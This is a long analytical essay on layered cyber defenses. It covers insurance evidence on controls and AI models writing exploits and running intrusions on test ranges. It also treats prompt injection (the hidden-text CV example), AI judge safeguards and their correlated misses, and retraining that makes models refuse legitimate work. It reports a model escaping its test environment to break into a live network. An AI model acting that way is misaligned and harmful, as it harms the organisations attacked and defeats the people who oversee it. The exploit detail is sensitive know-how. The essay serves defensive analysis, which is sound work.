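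The results for patching are similarly odd. A target of patching critical flaws within seven days was less strongly associated with safety than the same target for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. One possible reason is that only a quarter of firms had the target for high-severity flaws, and those firms were unusually diligent.

Both patching questions are about a target, which a firm may regularly miss. Firms also have a reason to overstate their controls, because insurers may refuse applicants without certain controls or charge them more. Overstatement usually makes a good control look weaker than it is. If a control cuts the incident rate from 10% to 2%, the true ratio is 5. But if a fifth of the firms that say they have the control don't, the rate among all firms that say they have it is 3.6%, and the measured ratio falls to 2.8.

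A trial that assigned a control to firms at random would avoid most of these problems, but none of the 18 studies was randomized. Woods and Seymour argue that correlations can still guide decisions when technical knowledge supports them. Technical knowledge plainly supports the correlation for patching, so there is good reason to believe that patching helps, but not to trust any particular estimate of how much.

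### Cyber Essentials on paper and in claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. Researchers have evaluated it in two very different ways.

For *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 in a public database for the two years before 2015. They examined the networks of four small firms and found that 137 of the vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. Two researchers then judged separately whether the five controls would have stopped an attacker from exploiting each of these. The controls at least partly mitigated 135 of the 137 (98.5%), with 95 fully mitigated (69.3%) and 40 partly mitigated (29.2%).

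The researchers studied real firms but estimated their protection by assuming nearly perfect use of the controls. Of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, 38 depended on the software's maker to release a patch, and until then an attacker might still get in. The sample also gave every vulnerability equal weight, although Woods and Seymour point out that attackers only ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities, which they choose for their own convenience. The test did not cover phishing or dishonest employees.

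Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, leaves out these qualifications. It reports that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities from the internet, omitting the word "partly".

Insurance claims are a more realistic test. The same evaluation cites 2022 data in which certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's anniversary, a UK minister gave a newer figure of 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

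The reported 80% gap in claims doesn't yet prove that certification prevents them, because organizations choose whether to seek a certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that just over 31,000 held one in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim and careless ones a 5% chance, only careful firms get certified, and the certificate itself does nothing. If four in five uncertified firms are careless, uncertified firms have an average chance of 4.2%, and certified firms make 76% fewer claims. Real firms may not differ this much, but in this example the choice to get certified is enough to produce a gap close to the reported one.

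Pye Tait raises the same concern. Most certified organizations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, and the evaluators suggest that such organizations may be predisposed to good security or overconfident about what they would have done. This weakens the case for the certificate more than the case for the controls, since a firm that would have patched its servers anyway still benefits from patching them.

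The minister also said that organizations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. When Pye Tait asked 315 organizations whether they had noticed such a reduction, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell. These answers show how little a single firm can learn from its own experience when incidents are rare. They don't refute the minister, who may have had other data.

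### Firewalls and VPNs as the way in

Insurance claims are now a large body of evidence against premise E, that a new layer adds no weakness of its own. Attackers got in through a VPN in 38% of the insurer At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. In the 2024 claims of another insurer, Coalition, they most often got in through perimeter security appliances, which typically combine a VPN and a firewall, according to Insurance Journal.

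The ransomware group Akira accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. From July it concentrated on SonicWall appliances, which 86% of its victims had. Many of these attacks went from entry to encryption within hours or even minutes. At-Bay thinks the group chose victims because they had the appliance, whatever their size or business. If so, some of these firms became targets because of a product they had bought for protection.

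Sophos identified the exploited flaw in 52 of its cases, about 35 of which involved one bug in SonicWall's operating system. An intruder on a firewall also starts from an unusually good position. In *The State of Ransomware 2026*, 59% of ransom demands after an attack through a firewall flaw were for $1 million or more, compared with 48% of all demands.

Estimates of the problem's size depend on how attacks are counted. At-Bay traced none of its 2025 ransomware claims to email, while Sophos found that victims blamed malicious email or phishing for half of their attacks. Two-stage attacks may explain some of the disagreement. If a clerk enters a password on a fake page and the attacker uses it on the VPN a week later, an insurer may record the VPN as the cause, while the victim may remember the email. The fault in that case is a login that accepted a password alone, since the VPN itself worked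 as designed.

Ransomware also accounts for only some claims. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes 58% of all claims to hijacked business email and fraudulent transfers. Among At-Bay's claims, attacks that began with email were about twice as common as those that began with remote access, but they cost $109,000 on average, compared with $433,000 for remote access. Multiplying frequency by average cost suggests that remote access caused nearly twice as much total loss.

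None of this means a firm would be safer without a firewall or VPN. Briefly's *Next-gen firewalls, VPNs can increase security risks* quotes an At-Bay finding that users of Cisco and Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to fall victim to ransomware as businesses where the insurer detected no VPN. But a business without a VPN may be small and keep everything in the cloud, with no internal network for ransomware to encrypt. The comparison therefore mixes the risk of using a VPN with the risk of having an internal network.

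The practical lesson is to maintain security appliances, since every attacker can reach them. Across all the exploited flaws that Sophos could identify, the median time from the vendor's advisory or patch to the attack was 322 days, so many of these victims had almost a year to fix a layer of defense they already owned.

### What one more control adds

Marsh warns readers not to multiply its ratios. Multiplying the five largest would imply that a firm with all five controls is about 174 times less likely to have an incident than a firm with none. Firms that have one control tend to have the others, so each ratio already includes part of the others' effect. Multiplying miss rates is a similar error when layers miss the same attacks and premise B fails, although here the overlap is in which firms have the controls.

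Studies of controls used together find much smaller effects. Woods and Seymour describe a survey of Israeli firms that examined six easy measures as a package: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, EDR, encryption, and no unsupported software. Of the firms without the package, 80% reported an attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of those with it, a ratio of 1.9. The survey counted self-reported attacks, many of them presumably minor, so it isn't directly comparable with Marsh's claims. It also doesn't give the effect of each measure, so a firm with five of the six can't tell what the sixth would add.

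The best recent evidence on adding one layer to another concerns human monitoring of EDR. At-Bay reports that 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. The only victims that escaped full encryption had both such a product and a service that monitored it day and night. This makes sense, because two-thirds of the attacks came at night or on a weekend, when a firm without such a service may have nobody to act on an alert. Adam's *ROI の定量化* ("Quantifying ROI") summarizes a Sophos-commissioned study in which firms with monitoring made claims 97.5% smaller on average than firms with endpoint protection alone.

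Both companies sell monitoring, and At-Bay leaves out two numbers that a buyer would need. It doesn't report how many monitored firms Akira encrypted anyway, or how many of its customers had EDR. Without the second number, a buyer can't tell from the 60% figure whether EDR is useless or very good. If 60% of all customers had EDR, the same share as among victims, firms with and without it fell victim at the same rate. If 82% did, as in Marsh's older sample, firms without EDR fell victim about three times as often as firms with it.

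Extending a control to more machines may be a better investment than buying another control. According to Shapefin, Marsh's later study found that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. In Sophos' incident review, 29% of cases involved unprotected machines at firms that had already bought protection.

There is less evidence that too many tools cause harm. In IBM's 2023 study of breach costs, which Woods and Seymour include, security system complexity was associated with a larger increase in cost than any other factor. But large firms have both more complex systems and more expensive breaches. Sophos advises firms to connect the tools they have before adding more, which is plausible, though Sophos sells connected tools. The designers of Cyber Essentials had less to gain and made a similar choice. According to NCSC's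 *Cyber Essentials brochure*, advisers proposed many additional controls, but the designers kept to five because each extra one would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

The value of one more layer is therefore largely unmeasured. Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, in *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, called for research on how the effectiveness of a set of controls changes when some are missing. That requires comparing many similar firms that differ in one control. A study would need about 3,200 firms in each group to detect a fall in the yearly incident rate from 10% to 8% by the usual statistical standards. Few researchers can recruit so many, but the insurer At-Bay already has more than 100,000 policy years of claims data. An insurer of that size could offer a free control to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' claims a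 year later.

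## Hard barriers, friction and automated attackers

Skilled intruders have limited time, so one who would need three weeks to get into the pump firm may well pick another victim. A control that only slows intruders down can therefore still protect the firm. But AI models can now write exploits and run whole intrusions for a few hundred dollars, which undermines premise C, that attackers get few tries or that each try is costly.

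How much automation helps an attacker depends on the kind of control. A hard barrier makes an action impossible unless the attacker finds a separate flaw. Friction leaves the action possible but makes it slow, tedious or expensive. If the firm's network equipment refuses all connections from the office zone to payroll, that is a hard barrier, and an intruder on the clerk's laptop needs a flaw in the equipment or another route. If the office zone can reach payroll, and the firm has only given the payroll server an uninformative name, the intruder faces friction. Checking 300 servers one at a time, at ten minutes each, takes up to 50 hours, while software that examines all 300 at once will find the right one in ten minutes.

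### Borderline cases

| Control | Kind of protection | Effect of cheap automated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-layout randomization | Barrier if a wrong guess ends the attack, friction if the attacker can keep guessing | Small in the first case, large in the second |
| Limit on login attempts | Friction, at a pace the defender sets | Small for one account, larger across many |
| Obscurity, such as unpublished program code | Friction | Large |
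| Patch that the firm has installed | Barrier against that flaw | None for that flaw |
| Patch that the firm has not installed yet | Friction | Large |

Randomization is the hardest to classify. If there are 65,536 possible positions and the program restarts after every crash, an attacker who guesses once a second needs at most 18 hours to find the right one. But a wrong guess in the kernel, the core of the operating system, usually crashes the whole machine, and thousands of crashes would attract attention.

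A limit on login attempts per account only delays an attacker, but faster software doesn't shorten the delay. At five guesses an hour, trying a million passwords on one account takes 23 years. But an attacker can try the five most common passwords on all 400 of the firm's accounts within an hour, so the firm also needs to watch for failed logins across accounts.

Half a century ago, Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works, and that ignorance has since become easier to overcome. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a model from the AI company Anthropic could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and that it then found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

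A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Until a firm installs the patch, its only protection is the time it takes to build an exploit from that information, which used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. A firm that patches after 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, is exposed for 22 days if the exploit takes 21 days to build, and for 42 days if it takes one.

### What Mythos Preview could and could not exploit

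Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. At first, the company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, partly because the model was skilled at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested the model on several kinds of software.

| Target | Result | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 working exploits, compared with two for the earlier model Opus 4.6 | No browser sandbox |
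| Linux kernel, from an ordinary account on the machine | Nearly a dozen working chains of two to four flaws | All enabled |
| Linux kernel, over a network | Found flaws but could not exploit them | All enabled |
| FreeBSD file server, over a network | Full control without a login | Enabled, but the expected ones did not cover this flaw |
| Software that separates virtual machines | Found a flaw but could not build a working exploit | Written in a memory-safe language |

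The Firefox comparison is the most widely useful measure of progress, since Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts at the same task. But it provides little evidence about layering, because the test left out the sandbox that normally confines a compromised browser process. In a separate test, Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

The two Linux results are more informative because they concern the same kernel. A single flaw often lets an attacker either read the kernel's memory or write to it, and neither is much use alone. An attacker who can write to memory without knowing its layout can't tell what the write will change. Mythos Preview got around this by finding another flaw that revealed the layout.

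It also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had exploited none of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defenses. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker with an account can run programs and observe their effects, while a remote attacker has fewer ways to look for the missing step in an exploit.

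The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and it selected 40 as promising. More than half of its attempts to exploit these succeeded. One exploit, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An up-to-date machine would have stopped it, because Linux's developers had patched both flaws more than a year before. A machine that applied least privilege would also have stopped it, because the exploit needed a network-administration permission that most hardened machines withhold.

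The FreeBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 17 years, let an attacker overflow a buffer. Two mitigations normally make such an overflow hard to exploit. One is a stack canary, a value next to the buffer that reveals an overflow when it changes. FreeBSD's compiler settings added canaries only to functions with character arrays, and this buffer held integers. The other is randomization of the kernel's position in memory, which FreeBSD didn't use. An administrator might have counted canaries as a layer, but an attack through this flaw didn't have to get past one, so premise A failed. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if they had only read the code, but trying to exploit it showed which defenses applied.

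Carlini and colleagues conclude that protections that rely mainly on friction may be much weaker against attackers who use models. They count memory randomization as a barrier, although their own model defeated it on Linux. Randomization still fits the definition of a barrier because the model needed a separate flaw each time, but a model that finds flaws easily also makes barriers easier to pass.

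### Exploit benchmarks

Two academic benchmarks followed within weeks. Each tests whether a model, given a known and already patched flaw, can write a working exploit, so neither measures how hard the flaw was to find. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic's models.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and leaves V8's internal sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code in the V8 process for 21 of them. The only other model to succeed did so for two, using a proprietary set of supporting tools. Models since Opus 4.6 could make some progress inside the sandbox, but getting out was much harder. The sandbox therefore stopped Mythos Preview about half the time and nearly every other model completely. Even a full success gives the attacker something like control of one browser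 tab, and the attacker must still get past the browser's outer defenses.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in many programs, including the Linux kernel. With two hours per task and security mitigations off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. That tenfold increase shows how much easier exploitation became, but it doesn't measure how well barriers hold, because the mitigations were off.

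### From one machine to a whole network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In its range The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do this in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed an industrial control range in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

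These runs were expensive at first. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from the April data that a human expert would have done the job faster, more cheaply and more reliably.

By December that estimate was out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of their completed runs, but an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median costs:

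| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no login for the network and had to take over the administrator account of its research division. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. At $168 per attempt, an attack that succeeds only once in ten attempts would still cost about $1,700 per success.

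The exercise lacked some defenses that would have mattered. Automated endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI responded to incidents, so the range did not test premise D. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. The patches dated from before September, and a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without breaking into the outer hosts. The result shows that models can get through many well-configured controls unaided, but not how they would do against a complete set of controls with someone watching.

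Tests on real products suggest that the best barriers still hold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found large gains on easy, medium and hard attacks against current software and hardware, but no success at the highest level. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the successful attacks involved browsers, phones and cloud databases, while fully hardened targets withstood every attempt. This may not last, since Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* says that researchers have already used Claude Mythos to exploit Apple's flagship security features.

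Attackers don't need access to the newest commercial models either. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model that anyone can download with an Anthropic model from June 2026. The two performed similarly on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest. AISI had estimated in July that downloadable models were four to seven months behind at hacking. Users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it.

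### AI-run intrusions

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, lists several real cases of automated attacks. Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in the fall of 2025 that AI carried out almost entirely. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's live network, using flaws it had discovered itself. In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

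Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Britain's NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, attackers combine hacking software built for security testing with cheap open models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October intrusion at the European Commission. The agency saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and it thinks good standard practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

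These cases show friction failing more clearly than they show barriers failing. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, whose only protection was that nobody had looked. They might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find them in minutes.

### Why cheap effort hurts friction more

Suppose three layers of friction each take an attacker 80 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. The attack costs $24,000, which is more than most thieves would spend on the pump firm. If a model does the work for a hundredth of the price, the attack costs $240. The model also lowers the cost of every other step in an attack graph that is difficult because it is tedious.

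Now suppose the firm has three barriers, each with an independent 30% chance of containing a usable flaw. The attacker needs a usable flaw in each one.

| Share of existing flaws that the attacker finds | Chance of passing one barrier | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a person with limited time) | 3% | 0.003% |
| 90% (a capable model) | 27% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 2.7% |

The model is more than 700 times as likely as the person to get through, so automation does weaken barriers. But no amount of searching raises the model's chance above 2.7%, because in the other cases there is no complete chain to find. Friction sets no such limit, since an attacker who can do enough work always gets through.

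The limit protects any one firm better than it protects firms as a group. An attacker who tries 1,000 such firms, each with its own flaws, would get into about 27 of them. Software also changes, and each new version may contain new flaws.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favor defense in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to find crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way to find flaws before release. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, makes the same point about the hacking tools of the 2000s and identifies the period before defenders adapt as the main danger. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests using models to harden systems and improve threat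 detection.

Overlap helps the defender here, although it weakens a stack of layers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender and the attacker each have a model that finds 60. The defender searches first and patches what it finds. If the models find unrelated flaws, the attacker will find about 24 of the 40 that the defender missed. If they find the same 60, the attacker finds nothing. Real searches fall in between because results vary from run to run. Mythos Preview's search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

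Finding flaws is only part of defense. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can automate more freely than defenders because it is clear whether an exploit has worked. Defenders often lack such clear feedback, and they work on live systems. A firewall rule that breaks a company's order system may do as much harm as an intruder, so a person has to weigh each change. Chismon considers autonomous defense too immature to rely on.

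Current attack tools give defenders a more immediate advantage because they search exhaustively, producing many failed attempts that defenders can notice. The NCSC finds these tools easy to detect. Zero Energy's median winning run of 15.4 hours would also have given a competent response team far more time than the 29-minute average breakout in CrowdStrike's data. Premise D can therefore make up for some of what premise C has lost, but only at firms that monitor their alerts day and night. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

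### Patching in a hurry

Faster patching turns friction back into a barrier, and one patch can break a whole attack chain. Software makers are responding with patches on a large scale. The NCSC's head said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

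Each patch is also a change that can go wrong. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. They add that rushing to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Experts told The Straits Times that emergency patches had become a major cause of some outages, but this doesn't establish how many of November's failures came from hurried patching.

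Whether a firm should rush to install a patch depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaw it fixes. Suppose the pump firm installs 200 patches a year. If it installs each within a day, one in 200 causes an outage that costs $20,000. Testing each patch for a week first reduces the rate to one in 2,000. An intrusion costs $400,000, and its probability is proportional to how long each flaw stays open.

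| Chance of an intrusion per flaw per week | Yearly cost if the firm patches within a day | Yearly cost if it tests for a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About $21,000 | About $10,000 |
| 0.1% | About $31,000 | About $82,000 |

Testing patches first saves the firm money at the lower risk, but patching quickly is cheaper if automated attackers make exploitation ten times as likely. The risk also differs between machines, so the firm could patch its VPN within hours and take the full week to test patches for an internal print server.

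The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy allows for this. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency wants organizations to patch in hours and reduce what they expose to the internet. A service taken off the internet no longer needs patching within hours, because an outside attacker must first find another way in.

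## What changes when a layer is a learned model

Suppose the pump firm installs an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments. Two safeguards check each payment before it goes out. One is a deterministic layer that applies fixed rules, such as allowing payments only to approved bank accounts. The other is a learned layer, a second model that reads the proposed payment and judges whether it looks suspicious.

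Security teams have used learned layers for years, for example in spam filters and EDR. This is a strong argument that some properties of AI safeguards differ from those of older controls only in degree, but a weaker one for other properties.

### Instructions hidden in a document

An attacker may not need a software flaw to misuse the agent. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's NCSC, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model does so.

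SQL injection, an older attack, looks similar. Websites use SQL to send commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type text that the database executes. Parameterized queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database never executes the text, whatever it contains, so the fix also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

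Language models have no equivalent fix. The recruiter's instructions and the CV reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give their own instructions priority, or scan for suspicious content. David C expects such measures to reduce the risk but doubts that anything will remove it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can always trick it into misusing its privileges. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from a researcher at OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

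People have the same weakness, which is the best argument that prompt injection is nothing new. The clerk who opened the false invoice also treated a stranger's message as an instruction. Firms manage this risk by limiting what a clerk can do and requiring a second signature on large payments, and the same measures suit an agent. But the pump firm's 400 employees don't all fall for the same email, whereas an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of a model can reuse it wherever that model does the same job.

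### Miss rates close to zero

The missing boundary would matter less if models resisted every injection, and the best ones are getting close. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 for an even chance of at least one success, compared with 18 before.

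Cheaper models do less well. GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, scores 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"). If the pump firm switched its payment agent from Astra to Luna to save money, about 20 times as many injections of this kind would succeed.

Repeated attacks on a real model are not independent, though. VentureBeat describes tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a computer with a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so the later attempts must have added little. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

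In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 1.5%. It also did not indicate how the model would do with a graphical interface.

Fixed rules also miss attacks, often more than a model does. But the list of approved accounts stops every payment to an account that isn't on it, unless the software that enforces the list has a flaw. It doesn't stop a false invoice that names an approved account. A learned layer may recognize that invoice, but there is no guarantee that it will catch every rewording. For a single attack, the two kinds of layer differ only in their miss rates. The list's guarantee becomes valuable when premise C (that attackers get few tries, or each is costly) fails and an attacker can try thousands of times.

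### No specification to check against

An auditor can check the approved-accounts rule by comparing its decisions with the list. There is no similar check for "block suspicious payments", because the developer has nothing but labeled examples to define "suspicious". A model trained on those examples may learn some feature that just happens to correlate with the labels.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it blocked none of the prompts that an attack program had optimized against it. A second probe distinguished two collections of harmless prompts better than it detected harm, so it had apparently learned something about where the prompts came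 from.

People also disagree about the correct labels. To test safeguards on AI agents, Yang used a collection of 224 actions that an independent annotator had labeled a second time. The annotator disagreed with the original labels on 31 actions, which the test left out. The measured miss rate also depends on how referrals are scored. One model acting as judge often referred actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't.

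Conventional software often lacks a complete specification as well. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Even there, someone had to decide what the specification should require, and the proof assumes that the hardware works. The practical difference is that when conventional software lets a bad payment through, an engineer can find the rule responsible and see why, but a learned judge's verdict usually has no single rule behind it.

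### Repair by retraining

An engineer can repair a rule-based layer by correcting the rule, but the usual repair for a learned layer is to retrain the model. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes how developers do this for prompt injection. An automated attacker searches for injections that work on the model, and the developer trains the model on them until it ignores them and finishes the user's task.

Retraining a model on more prompt injections doesn't always make it more resistant to new ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which the PIPETTE researchers ran two attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on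 the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

The researchers think the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few tricks. With 40 tasks, chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. They also chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so neither figure is a typical miss rate.

Retraining can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. According to Zorz, agents hardened by standard methods can learn to abandon a task whenever the data looks suspicious. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic also found that some of Claude Fable 5's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. The company mostly dealt with this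 by changing the model's standing instructions, and left fixing it through training to later versions. Anthropic doesn't say which part of the training caused either change.

A firm that rents its judge model from a supplier may not get to choose when the model changes. Yang tested two versions of one judge on 560 actions that it should have blocked and 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the dangerous actions and flagged 76 of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and flagged 4. The test conditions also differed somewhat, but Yang attributes most of the increase in misses to the new version. In the same study, Yang sent 112 batches of requests to another judge, and the supplier answered 50 of the batches with a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was one field in the log.

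Ordinary patches have side effects too, as the CrowdStrike update showed. AI developers also test for them. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, from earlier rounds of testing. Hardening a model doesn't always cause side effects. PIPETTE rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request. The hardened agent finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86%. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks.

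A software engineer can usually see which parts of a program a patch touches. But retraining a model adjusts numbers throughout it, so the developer has to test it to find out what else changed, and tests cover only the behavior someone thought to check.

### When two judges count as one and a third

Yang tested whether a second judge model would catch what the first one missed. The test used the same 560 dangerous actions, part of a set of 1,119 labeled actions such as commands, file changes and cloud settings. The fixed rules were 174 text patterns. The judges were three Claude models and one from OpenAI, and each saw only the proposed action, without the conversation that led to it.

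| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | 2.1 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3 |

The last column gives each pair's worth in independent layers, the measure introduced under premise B. For layers with different miss rates, the formula is:

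equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. For the rule layer and the judge, it is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119. Seven misses in 560 is a rate of 0.0125, so the count is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 4.38 / 2.13, or about 2.1. For the two judges, the count is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3. Two judges that missed exactly the same actions would have a count of 1.

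On a scale from 0% (independent failures) to 100% (complete overlap), the two judges are at 43%, about twice as high as the conventional products in Frei's tests. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but they suggest that overlapping failures, already a problem with conventional products, are worse with learned judges.

When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and all four together to only 1.65. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek were together equivalent to 1.26 layers. Adding the rule layer to three judges helped more than adding the fourth judge. Across the four possible trios, the rule layer caught 86 of the actions that a trio had missed, while the remaining judge caught 22.

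Improving a layer on its own can also be wasted effort. Adding extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but those rules caught nothing that any trio of judges had missed.

These results have several limits:

- No attacker adapted to the layers, so the 1.3% doesn't predict what would happen if someone searched for actions that both layers miss.
- The rules did much worse on unfamiliar actions. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that their developers had used to tune or correct them, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in a third that they had not. On such actions, adding the rules would stop only about half of what a judge misses, even if their misses were independent.
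- Seven joint misses are too few to establish independence. On a collection from another team, where every layer missed most of the actions, the rule layer and the judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.
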